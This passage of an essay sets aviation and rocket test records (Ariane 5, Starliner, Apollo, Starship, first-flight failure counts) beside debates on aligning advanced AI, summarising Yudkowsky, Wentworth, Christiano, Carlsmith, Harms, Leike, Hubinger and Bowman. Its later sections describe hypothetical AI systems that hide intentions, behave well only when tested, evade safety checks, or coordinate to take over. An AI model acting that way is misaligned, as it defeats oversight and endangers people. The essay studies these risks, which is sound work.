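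Boeing had tested the mission in segments. Its joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated, before the wrong time could have any visible effect. Testers who start partway through a mission have to assume that the earlier part left everything in the right state, and on this flight it had not. A single run from before launch to the first engine firing in orbit would have shown the mistake.

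The NASA and Boeing reviewers reached the same view. They found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, according to GeekWire, and NASA eventually counted 80 recommendations. One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much of the real hardware as possible, IPS News reports. The Ariane investigators had recommended something similar 24 years earlier.

Starliner's flight was one step in an incremental program. Because it carried no crew, its faults endangered no one, but it did not reveal every fault. A second uncrewed flight reached the station in 2022 despite some thruster failures. More thrusters failed in 2024 as the capsule approached the station with two astronauts aboard, and NASA decided to bring it back empty.

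### An incremental program that worked

More experience with the earlier version would not have prevented any of these failures. Another hundred Ariane 4 launches would have followed Ariane 4's trajectory, and another dozen heavy, stiff bridges would have stood still in the wind. In the formula for inherited records, the weak point was q, the probability that the old record applies to the new system. An incremental program can raise q if each step exposes the system to some of the conditions it will eventually face.

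NASA's crewed Apollo flights built up to the Moon landing in steps. In October 1968, Apollo 7 tested the command module, the part of the spacecraft that carried the crew home, in Earth orbit. Apollo 8 took it around the Moon. Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander close to the Earth, and Apollo 10 took both craft to the Moon and flew the lander to within 15 kilometers of the surface. By the time Apollo 11 left in July 1969, crews had rehearsed everything except the final descent, the landing, work on the surface, and takeoff from it. Apollo 10 also tested how the stages of the mission fit together, because it ran nearly the whole mission in order with the real equipment.

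*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* says that NASA skipped no step in this sequence and never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule. But NASA did change Apollo 8's mission when the lander fell behind schedule. The sequence still worked because NASA learned something from each flight that it needed for the next.

Feynman favored the same approach for building a single machine. Builders of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and only then the whole engine, so they find most faults while fixes are still cheap. NASA's contractors designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When turbine blades cracked, engineers had trouble telling whether the metal, the heat or the vibration was the cause, and even a simple fix could require redesigning the engine.

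Even after four rehearsals, the Apollo 11 lander's computer ran out of capacity during the descent and set off alarms that had not occurred on Apollo 10. Its programmers had not foreseen this cause, but they had prepared for overload in general, so the computer dropped its less urgent tasks, restarted and kept steering. As a similar precaution, the Ariane investigators later asked that a guidance unit keep sending its best estimate after an error instead of shutting down.

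## Counts across many programs: first flights and overlapping development

The programs described so far are all famous, so they can't show how often a complete machine works the first time. Rockets suit a wider count because orbital launches are now hard to hide and nearly all modern rockets first fly with every stage live. A list of first flights is therefore close to a list of all-up trials, each made after years of ground tests.

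Most orbital launches succeed, but new rockets fail much more often. *Satellite statistics*, a catalog on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 403 failures in 7,390 attempts since the space age began, or about 5 percent. Only 6 of the first 226 attempts in 2026 failed.

### First, second and later flights

Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists rockets that first flew between 2010 and spring 2025. The middle column below gives the failures among all of them, and the right-hand column covers only the twelve that had flown at least five times.

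| Flight | Failures, all new rockets | Failures, the twelve with five flights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 (45%) | 4 of 12 |
| Second | 7 of 26 (27%) | 1 of 12 |
| Third | 1 of 18 (6%) | 0 of 12 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 12 |

Some of the improvement in the middle column comes from rockets dropping out. Of the 18 that failed on their first flight, five had not flown again by spring 2025. The 12 rockets in the right-hand column also improved, from 4 failures in their 12 first flights to 3 in their next 48. But this comparison also favors survivors, since a rocket that kept failing would probably not have reached a fifth flight.

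Thirteen of the rockets succeeded on their first flight and flew again, and two of these, China's Long March 5 and Europe's Vega-C, failed on their second flight. Another 13 failed on their first flight and flew again, and five of these also failed on their second. With so few rockets, the difference between two failures and five could easily be chance.

An older count gives almost the same rate for first flights. In 2006, a writer in The Space Review counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of every launcher family since Sputnik. A reply in the same publication objected that the list mixed rockets built from scratch with improved versions of rockets that had already flown. That objection applies to most such counts, and it matters here because an improved version has a predecessor.

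### Developers with and without a record

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, needs these figures to estimate the danger to people on the ground. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) separates developers by experience. Between 1980 and 2002, developers who had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts to launch a new one. Experienced developers, meaning those with at least one earlier rocket that failed no more than a third of the time, failed in 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of experienced developers would occur about 2 percent of the time.

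The Space Review's *First flight facts*, also from 2006, covers 29 first flights over the same period and reports failure rates of 73 percent for novices and 33 percent for experienced companies. That is one more failure among the experienced companies, probably because the article also counts a payload left in the wrong orbit. On second flights, the failure rates were 57 percent for novices and 38 percent for experienced companies. The novices' rate fell to 33 percent by the third flight, but the article attributes this at least as much to companies giving up as to companies learning.

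Failure rates also differ among new operators. An example in the FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* (August 2025) uses 67 first and second flights of new rockets by new operators, 19 of which failed. FAA analysts sorted the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. One group had 10 failures in 14 flights, and the other two together had 9 in 53.

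The rate drops much further when the count includes modified rockets. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) looked at experienced American developers from 1980 to 2017 and counted a rocket as new after any significant change, such as a new engine or a different upper stage. They found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights, about 10 percent. Most of the rockets on their list are variants of a few families, such as Atlas, Delta and Titan.

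These figures fit the idea that predecessors help most when the new rocket closely resembles them, but they don't prove it. A company that has already built a successful rocket usually also has more money, established suppliers, and customers who insist on thorough testing, and any of these might explain part of the gap.

### How much of a record a new rocket inherits

Cross and Vesely, who worked on risk at NASA, studied why new rockets fail much more often than engineers predict. The usual method adds up the risks of the individual parts, much as von Braun's engineers multiplied the parts' reliabilities. This estimate applies to a mature rocket, after years of flights have exposed the worst faults. A rocket on its first flight may still have design errors, bad installation, and faults affecting several parts at once that limited testing of the whole system missed. Cross and Vesely estimate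 that an average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature.

They also analyzed a hypothetical rocket with three main engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. With no credit for earlier hardware, they estimated a 13.4 percent chance of failure on its first flight. They then supposed that the boosters, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment had already flown on other rockets, and credited each of these parts with five flights. This lowered the estimate to 9.0 percent. About four-fifths of the remaining risk came from the new main engines, the software and electronics, and the separation of the stages and nose cone, none of which had a flight record. The result is an illustration, because the amount of credit was a matter of judgment. It suggests that a rocket can reuse a lot of proven hardware and still have most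 of the risk of an all-new one.

The FAA's draft circular takes a similar approach, letting operators give an earlier version's flights a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it was. A rocket assembled from stages and guidance equipment that have all flown before, but never together, counts as a significant change, and its predecessors' flights may get little or no weight. Smaller changes, such as a new joint design or refined guidance software, normally don't reduce the weight of earlier flights. That seems too generous as a general rule, because the joint that failed fatally on the Shuttle was a modified version of the Titan's.

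Once a rocket has flown twice, its estimated chance of failure starts to depend mainly on its own record. Under the 2005 guide, an operator whose first two flights succeeded should normally assume a 28 percent chance of failure on the third. After eight flights without a failure, the figure is still 9 percent. After one success and one failure, it is 50 percent, and the Saturn V's record before it carried a crew can fairly be scored that way. The FAA allows adjustments when engineers have found and fixed the cause of a failure. NASA's confidence in Apollo 8 depended on a very large adjustment of this kind.

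### Starship and the rockets meant to work the first time

SpaceX developed Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, by launching prototypes and expecting to lose some. It launched the first complete one in April 2023. By the start of December 2026 it had flown fifteen, and Lausson expected a sixteenth that month (*Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, 2026).

Starship's first 13 flights stopped short of orbit on purpose, according to Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026). The seventh and eighth both exploded over the Caribbean (Payload, *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, 2025), and three of the five flights in 2025 reached their planned altitude (Aviation Week, *SpaceOps*, 2026). Spaceflight Now called the thirteenth, in July 2026, "mostly successful", though the booster hit the water hard (*Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up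 mostly successful test flight*, 2026).

Starship reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX's commentator announced that the ship would not go into orbit, but controllers went ahead after establishing that the engines needed for the rest of the flight were healthy. The ship released 26 working satellites, but SpaceX brought it down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six. The booster also had engine trouble. According to the company's account, which David (2026) reproduces in *SpaceX Report*, 31 of 33 engines relit for the burn back toward the coast. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that on the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, as it had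 on three earlier flights, but diverted it into the sea, according to Boyle (2026) in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*.

Three other large American rockets were supposed to work from the start, and all three reached orbit on their first flights: NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) in November 2022, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan in January 2024, and Blue Origin's New Glenn in January 2025. Three successes out of three only rule out failure rates above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This sample also excludes Europe's Ariane 6 and Japan's H3, which came from equally experienced organizations with the same aim and both failed on their first flights, according to Slingshot's list. New Glenn also ran into trouble later, and by the end of June 2026 Blue Origin was planning its return to flight, the industry's term for resuming launches after a grounding,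 according to a headline in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026).

Definitions of success also varied across these programs. Slingshot's list counts New Glenn's first flight as a success because it reached orbit, although the booster's engines failed to relight for landing and the booster was lost. Under the FAA's draft circular, the unplanned loss of a vehicle normally counts as a failure. Vulcan's second flight is also listed as a success, even though one of its solid boosters lost its nozzle during ascent. After Isar Aerospace's Spectrum fell into the sea in March 2025, Isar's chief executive called the flight "a great success" because it had lasted 30 seconds. Starship isn't on the list. Counted as an orbital rocket, it needed 14 flights, but most of those had other goals. SpaceX was also trying to recover and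 reuse both stages, which none of the other programs attempted.

The cost of losing a vehicle largely explains the choice of method. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each SLS would cost $2.2 billion to build, so NASA could not have afforded to destroy several to find their faults. Starship prototypes cost a small fraction of that, and SpaceX builds them on a production line. The FAA's draft circular notes that developers who "fail fast" generally have more failures on early flights than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch. More early failures are to be expected if these developers use cheap rockets to find problems, and they don't show that the finished rockets are less reliable.

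### Production before the tests are over

A developer can also start relying on a system while still testing it. In August 2026, a month before Starship first reached orbit, SpaceX stopped launching Starlink satellites from Florida on its older Falcon 9, as part of the move to Starship. It kept launching them on Falcon 9 from California, so a failed Starship test would have delayed its plans without halting them.

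In American weapons programs, starting production before testing is finished is called concurrency. The F-35 fighter is the best-known example. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, received the first production contract in 2007, within a year of the first flight, but the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024. By then the company had delivered more than 990 aircraft, and many of the early ones had needed modifications to fix faults found in testing.

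Concurrency makes each fault more expensive to fix, because engineers have to correct it in every copy already built. But the aircraft enter service years sooner, and their pilots find faults that test crews might miss. Like the Saturn V, though, the F-35 is a famous case, and a single program can't show whether overlap usually leads to delays and higher costs. Programs under pressure to deliver quickly may be more likely both to overlap their phases and to run into trouble, in which case the two would be correlated even if overlap did no harm.

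### What the counts leave out

Developers choose all-up or incremental testing based on how hard the project is, how much each vehicle costs and how much they already know, not at random. If they test easier designs all-up and harder ones in steps, all-up testing will look better than it is. The bias can also run the other way, since a new company may choose all-up testing because it can't afford to test in steps. Rocket size also complicates comparisons. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts reliability for American national security launches from a history of more than 800 missions, found that medium-sized rockets had been more reliable than either small or heavy ones.

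The counts leave out some failures. A developer may cancel a rocket before it flies, perhaps because ground tests went badly. Under the FAA's 2005 definition, an explosion on the pad before liftoff isn't part of a rocket's flight history either. So the 55 percent success rate on first flights applies only to rockets that flew, and the share of all rocket projects that would have worked the first time is presumably lower.

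Almost every developer in the data could also survive a failure. SpaceX was nearly an exception. Its first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights, each time for a different reason, and Foust writes that a fourth failure could have put the company out of business. If SpaceX had only had enough money for three rockets, it would have given up, as other newcomers did.

SpaceX was more cautious where a failure could have hurt other people. The upper stage has to reenter over land to reach the launch tower in Texas, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said his biggest worry was that it would break up and drop debris on people. SpaceX considered trying a tower catch on flight 14, but sent the upper stage to the ocean again and waited for flight 15. By then an upper stage had come down on target in the Indian Ocean and stayed in one piece. Even so, in September Musk put the chance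 of a successful catch at 50 to 60 percent.

The clearest pattern in these counts is the drop in failures after the first flight. The drop depends on having a second flight, because engineers learned what was wrong with a rocket by losing one and then built another. On a first critical try, they would have only the odds in the top row of the table, improved by whatever they had learned from earlier rockets and ground tests.

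## Whether the engineering record carries over to AI

People disagree about whether developers will still be able to fail and try again once an AI system can overpower them and, if not, how much they can learn beforehand.

### A step with no rehearsal

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, no AI or group of AIs could kill everyone, so people can survive failed tests. In the second, called After, some AI or group of AIs could. People have to test every alignment method in the first period, but it has to work in the second.

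Their example is a coworker, Bob, whom someone is thinking of making dictator of the country. Testing him first as the mock dictator of a town would not show what he would do with a real army, because he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, and train it to decline. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on a system foolish enough to believe the trick. An AI told it holds a weapon is also in a different position from one that built the weapon and understands it in detail. To apply the result to a smarter system, researchers would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable. That theory would get its first real test only when an AI actually had the chance to seize power.

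A method can also have an excellent record and fail outside the range where people have tried it, as Ariane 4's guidance software did when it was reused on Ariane 5. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Newton's laws break down at the speeds involved, but physicists who knew only those laws would have felt ready. They would have had a vast number of successful predictions and a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

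Yudkowsky argues from history in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). Besides Viking 1 and Mars Observer, he discusses the Maginot Line, fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners had learned from the First World War, and the forts would have worked well in that war. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. In 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France fell. France could lose battles and learn from them, but it couldn't start the war again. Similarly, a new company can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to stay in business.

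Yudkowsky's essay accepts that people can learn about strong systems from weak ones, though critics sometimes take him to deny it. He writes that Mars Observer might have failed sooner without earlier probes. NASA had learned a great deal from them, but not enough. A reader defending the essay compares the misunderstanding to a person who is asked whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent and replies that selling paintings brings in money.

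Examples chosen because they failed can show that a serious, well-informed effort can fail, but not how often this happens. Curiosity's landing was also new, and it worked. Yudkowsky explains such successes by saying that good engineers attempt only what they already have scientific reason to expect will work. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops aging would refuse, however careful the procedures. Yudkowsky thinks aligning a superintelligence is more like making the virus than like sending a probe to Mars. Whether he is right depends on how well people understand AI, which can't be determined from the history of space probes.

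### How trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth begins *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) by arguing that people will probably survive if they can see alignment problems and fix them one by one. Most of the danger therefore lies in cases where this process breaks down, so he thinks research should focus on those cases.

Iteration might fail because capabilities jump so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right, or because a system behaves well to deceive its developers. These causes are widely known, but Wentworth thinks some less dramatic ones lead to failure more reliably.

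Training can hide problems. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, and the executive knows less than before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people judge favorably, has the same flaw. It corrects faults that people notice but can reward those they overlook.

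People may not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home, build it and find that it works perfectly. If nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, nobody will test for that. Evidence can also arrive too late. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

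Trial and error also favors goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn by experiment how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't learn in the same way how to help them decide whether they should, because a test of the result might count successful persuasion as good advice.

Some of these failures have already happened with ordinary machines. Hubble's makers trusted the wrong measuring instrument, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge didn't know which motion to test for. Neither case involved deception or a sudden jump in capability. Most organizations hide some problems and survive, but Wentworth replies that people have so far lacked the means to make such mistakes fatal to everyone.

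### How much weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, responded to Yudkowsky's list of dangers. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. He argues that researchers can create and study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including models that deceive their trainers.

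Christiano also doubts that any method will have to make a single leap from weak systems to very strong ones, because developers keep training as intelligence increases. Before any AI could design molecular machines able to overpower humanity, others would have done things only slightly less impressive. But Christiano thinks the transition could take only a few years, and that companies can make valuable products without solving alignment. Unlike an airline, which soon loses customers if its planes crash, an AI company may get no such warning until it is too late.

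In a comment on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, describes the danger as a series of risks, with each new level of capability bringing some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Preparation with weaker systems can lower that chance. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the systems resemble the next ones. On this account, the two sides disagree about how much preparation helps. That quantity is close to q in the formula for inherited records, the probability that a predecessor's record applies to its successor. Nobody in the exchange measures it.

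People may also have some influence over whether a critical try happens at all. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind | What AI agents could do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | A group could take over by working together, and its members are able to coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and block their means of coordinating |
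| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power within a short period could disempower humanity, without coordinating | Very hard, because blocking coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from gaining such an advantage, and might succeed. But they would probably use other AI agents to restrain the most powerful one, and those agents might be able to take over together. Even agents that never communicate could act at about the same time, for instance if a war gave them all an opportunity. Testing one model on its own therefore reveals little about several of these dangers.

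Carlsmith's example of success on a first try is the moon landing, which people rehearsed in similar settings with lower stakes. AI may not offer such settings, especially if the systems work against attempts to learn their motives.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks the engineering record will carry over to AI. He objects to the Bob example because there will be many Bobs. Developers already give AI systems short programming tasks and will later give them longer tasks with more responsibility. Before anyone puts a Bob in charge of a country, earlier Bobs will have run real towns and provinces. For the disaster to come without warning, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak instead expects a series of growing failures, and thinks that if things end badly, it will be because people missed many chances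 to prevent it.

NASA had many chances to fix the Shuttle's O-rings before *Challenger*, so repeated visible failures do not guarantee safety. A developer under pressure might train a model until the bad behavior becomes rare, then build a stronger model with a fault that is harder to see. And even if developers correct every failure they find, they will have tested their monitoring only on systems that could not yet defeat their developers.

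*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Max Harms, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the chances that careful iteration would work. Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Its training has made it imperfectly corrigible, meaning that it mostly accepts correction and shutdown. The people in charge are extremely cautious, and specialists inspect its reasoning.

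Harms groups Wentworth's causes under three headings and guesses how likely each is to bring disaster: 25 percent for jumps in capability, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what to aim for or how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11.

Harms offers this 11 percent estimate as thinking aloud, and says that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. The estimate depends heavily on the three dangers being independent. With the same guesses, the chance of success could be as high as 30 percent if teams that avoid one danger tend to avoid the others, or zero if avoiding one makes another more likely.

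Wentworth objected in the comments that training rewards a model for looking corrigible and puts no direct pressure on how it thinks. A model might score better by pretending to search its own mind for bad intentions than by actually searching. Harms compared the training to teaching algebra. A teacher sees only a student's answers, but enough correct answers to hard questions, with precautions against cheating, give good reason to think the student understands. The comparison works better for skills than for motives, a difficulty Harms also raises. A capable model with the wrong goals could give the right answer every time, while a student who can't do algebra will eventually get a question wrong.

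### Aligning a researcher first

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, returns to his idea that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. In his view, they need instead to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it with that research more than they trust themselves. People can understand its work because it is in their own field.

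Leike is optimistic partly because recent models have done better in alignment audits. He also expects the automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code by the end of 2025.

Under this plan, the first system people must trust is weaker than a superintelligence, and so easier to test and stop. But the automated researcher still has to align its successor, and people will be able to check less and less of that work. Automated alignment research is one of what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results are difficult to grade. He says these tasks remain a problem, and his team spent much of 2025 on them without much progress. He suggests concentrating on areas where researchers can measure progress, and asking models to replicate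 important results many times.

A commenter on Leike's essay doubts that this would catch the worst mistakes. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different errors and criticize one another. Copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same error. Repeating an experiment with the same model is therefore a little like relying on Ariane 5's backup guidance unit, which had the same fault as the main one. Research also involves small judgments at every stage, from how to structure code to what to plot, so nobody can check them separately.

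Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, supports automating alignment research but thinks people must keep working on the hard parts. People may have to solve some of those problems to align the automated researcher, and a race between developers might leave it too little time to solve the rest. Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that existing models had not yet presented the hard parts. People could still read a record of what a model had done and judge whether it was bad. Misaligned models had been easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved in made-up scenarios designed to expose them.

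Hubinger worried most about training AI systems on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because this rewards them for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that such training would lead to catastrophe. By late 2025 developers had done little of it. He expects that they will eventually have to get alignment right on the first try, by designing training they trust even though they can't evaluate the result. He thinks the best evidence for such a design would come from trying it on model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in ways they know how to detect.

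Sam Bowman's plan in *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025) relies on catching misalignment when it happens. Developers fine-tune a model and examine it in several largely independent ways, including behavioral tests and inspection of its internals. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in the fine-tuning and try again. If the same failure keeps returning, they change plans. They also keep monitoring the model after release.

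Bowman thinks that roughly six well-built checks should be enough for systems near the level of human experts. This depends on whether the checks fail independently and how many models developers try. Suppose each of six checks misses a misaligned model half the time. If the misses are independent, all six will miss the same model with probability 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent. But if developers produce 20 misaligned models in a row, the chance that at least one passes every check is about 27 percent, and they will keep that one. The risk is higher if the checks share blind spots.

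Bowman acknowledges this problem, which he calls selection pressure. He thinks developers with excellent checks might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but those with only two or three checks and bad luck could fail after a handful of repetitions. He also expects the plan to become less reliable with systems that reason far better than people, which might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of. In his view, early alignment work will resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, because developers won't understand their systems well enough to be very confident in them.

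### The conditions behind engineering success

Curiosity's engineers could calculate most of a landing nobody had made before, because they knew the laws of motion and had measured most of the quantities that mattered. Nobody has comparable laws for what an AI will pursue after further training. Engineers can sometimes manage without a theory if they can afford to fail and try again. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) traces steam power from about 1700, well over a century before scientists had the basic laws of thermodynamics. Early engines often exploded, and their builders learned from the explosions. On a first critical try with AI, developers would have neither a theory to calculate from nor earlier failures to learn from.

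Engineers building the Saturn V benefited from being able to test each stage separately on a stand. A language model has no comparable parts, and although developers can examine it at several points during training, good behavior at one point doesn't guarantee good behavior later. Developers can, however, separately test the safeguards around a model, such as monitors and limits on access, by trying to defeat each one.

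Finding the cause of a failure is in some ways easier with AI than with spacecraft. After Mars Observer disappeared, investigators had no data from the moment of the loss. If an AI model misbehaves in a test, its developers still have the model and can repeat the test thousands of times, or retrain the model without the examples they suspect caused the problem. This helps only with failures that people notice, and noticing them becomes harder as people lose the ability to judge what a system has done.

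For now, AI developers can also discard a bad training run and try again, much as SpaceX could lose a Starship prototype and build another, but they would have no further attempts after a successful AI takeover.

None of the machines in the engineering record could behave differently because someone was testing it. The Saturn V's igniter line broke in a vacuum chamber just as it had in flight. A capable AI model, however, might detect that it is being tested and behave safely only then. Developers can make tests more realistic, but one important difference will remain, because they can't safely give a model under test a real opportunity to take over.

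The methods that assume a next step meet these conditions to different degrees. None can rely on an established theory.

| Method | Separately testable parts | Failures people can diagnose | Spare attempts | System indifferent to tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative deployment | Few; each release is a whole system | Yes, if someone notices them | Until one does permanent harm | Matters less in real use, though a model could wait for a better chance |
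| Weak-to-strong generalization | Yes; it isolates the effect of a weak teacher | Yes; researchers know the right answers | Yes, in the laboratory | Assumed |
| Automated alignment research | Some; certain tasks have scores | Only where people can check the work | Until people hand over control | No; a misaligned researcher has reason to behave |
| Extrapolation from small models | No; it compares whole models | Partly; a missed prediction may not reveal its cause | Yes, and cheap | More likely for small models than large ones |
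| Bumpers | Yes; developers can test each check | Yes; retraining depends on it | Yes, but each retry weakens the checks | No; the plan needs a check that the model can't evade |

Weak-to-strong generalization does well in this comparison partly because it is a laboratory experiment, so its failures don't endanger anyone. Iterative deployment gives the best evidence about behavior in real use, but collecting that evidence puts people at risk. All five methods allow some failed attempts at first, so their safety depends on whether developers learn enough before those attempts run out.

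### Rival readings of Apollo

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents Apollo as a model for AI companies. It praises NASA's independent checks, its review boards that could halt work, and its sequence of missions, in which it claims "No step was skipped." That claim is hard to reconcile with the decision to test all-up. Before the first Saturn V flew, Mueller's memo had eliminated a series of flights with inert upper stages.

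NASA later dropped more steps. Its November 1967 plan included a second uncrewed test of the lunar lander and a third uncrewed Saturn V flight. According to NASA's history, managers canceled the lander test because the first had gone well enough. They put a crew on the third Saturn V even though the second flight had gone badly.

In August 1968, with the lander still late, Apollo spacecraft program manager George Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without it. NASA's *One Year Before the Moon Landing* explains that the deadline was close and that intelligence reports suggested the Soviets might send people around the Moon that year. NASA never flew the mission that the new plan replaced, which would have taken a crew 4,600 miles from Earth and brought them back at the speed of a return from the Moon. *Tastes of Triumph*, a chapter in a history of the Apollo spacecraft, says planners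 had to try "some short cuts on the route to the moon."

Even so, Apollo followed a sequence. *The Apollo flights* describes how the engineer Owen Maynard divided the journey into lettered missions, beginning with A, an uncrewed test of the Saturn V and the command module's reentry. Each letter stood for something NASA had to demonstrate, which might take more than one flight. Managers could therefore drop a flight if they thought an earlier one had shown what they needed. But James Webb, NASA's administrator, would not formally approve Apollo 8's trip to the Moon until Apollo 7 had succeeded. And after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and waited more than twenty months before flying a crew.

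NASA did skip steps, but it usually had evidence that it could do without them. A rule that allows skipping steps on such evidence is harder to apply than one that forbids it, because somebody has to judge what the earlier tests showed. Saturn V engineers could check their judgment by firing the repaired stages on the ground. AI evaluators often can't agree whether a good result shows that a model is aligned or only that it behaved well in a test.

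Others use Apollo as a measure of effort. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and the P versus NP problem in computer science, to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment* uses estimates from AI models to put Apollo and the rocketry that led to it at about 3.5 million person-years of work. Its estimates for AI safety and alignment so far run from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, less than 1 percent of that. But the Apollo figure covers all of the engineering, while the AI figure leaves out most of the work of building the models. For steam engines, the essay counts only safety work, which makes the comparison fairer, and estimates 15,000 to 30,000 person-years. It concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than Apollo. Even a correct estimate of effort would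 not show whether people can rehearse the dangerous step, as Apollo's crews did.

### Making each step smaller

Developers could rely less on past lessons carrying over by making each successor more like its predecessor. They would train each model to be only slightly more capable than the last, and would not start on the next until they could show that the current one was aligned and explain why. Before testing each model, they would write down how they expected it to behave, so that they had a record of when their theories succeeded and failed. Meanwhile, governments and companies would strengthen computer security, pandemic defenses and backups for essential services, making it more likely that a failure would be small enough to survive and study.

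A small increase in capability can greatly increase an AI's opportunity to take over, because one model may be just too weak to do it and the next, only slightly stronger, may be able to. If the chance of success rises gradually, an AI that expects a stronger rival to replace it might try when its chances are only 10 percent, which would give people a warning, but a more patient one might wait. Strong outside defenses would make more of these capability increases survivable, as would achieving Carlsmith's aim of keeping the world able to stop any single agent.

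Developers would also need to measure capability well enough to know how large each step was, and to stop if a model improved more than they expected. All of this takes time. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* proposes that outside evaluators get at least sixty business days with each frontier model, and that an independent body have the power to halt progress. If each assessment had to finish before the next began, developers could take about four steps a year. According to the essay, releases were only weeks apart by the spring of 2026.

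If only one company adopted this schedule, it would fall behind its competitors, and companies taking larger steps would have the most capable systems. The bumpers plan has a similar weakness, since Anthropic says it can work only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time to retrain a model that fails. Small steps therefore require either an agreement among the leading developers or rules that bind them all, along with a way to check that none is secretly moving faster.

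## Experiments on whether alignment methods work on stronger models

Researchers can measure carry-over directly by developing an alignment method on one model and applying it to a stronger one.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from OpenAI, introduced experiments in which a stronger model is trained on labels from a weaker one.

1. Researchers train a small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
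2. They train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it can do. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60 percent of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

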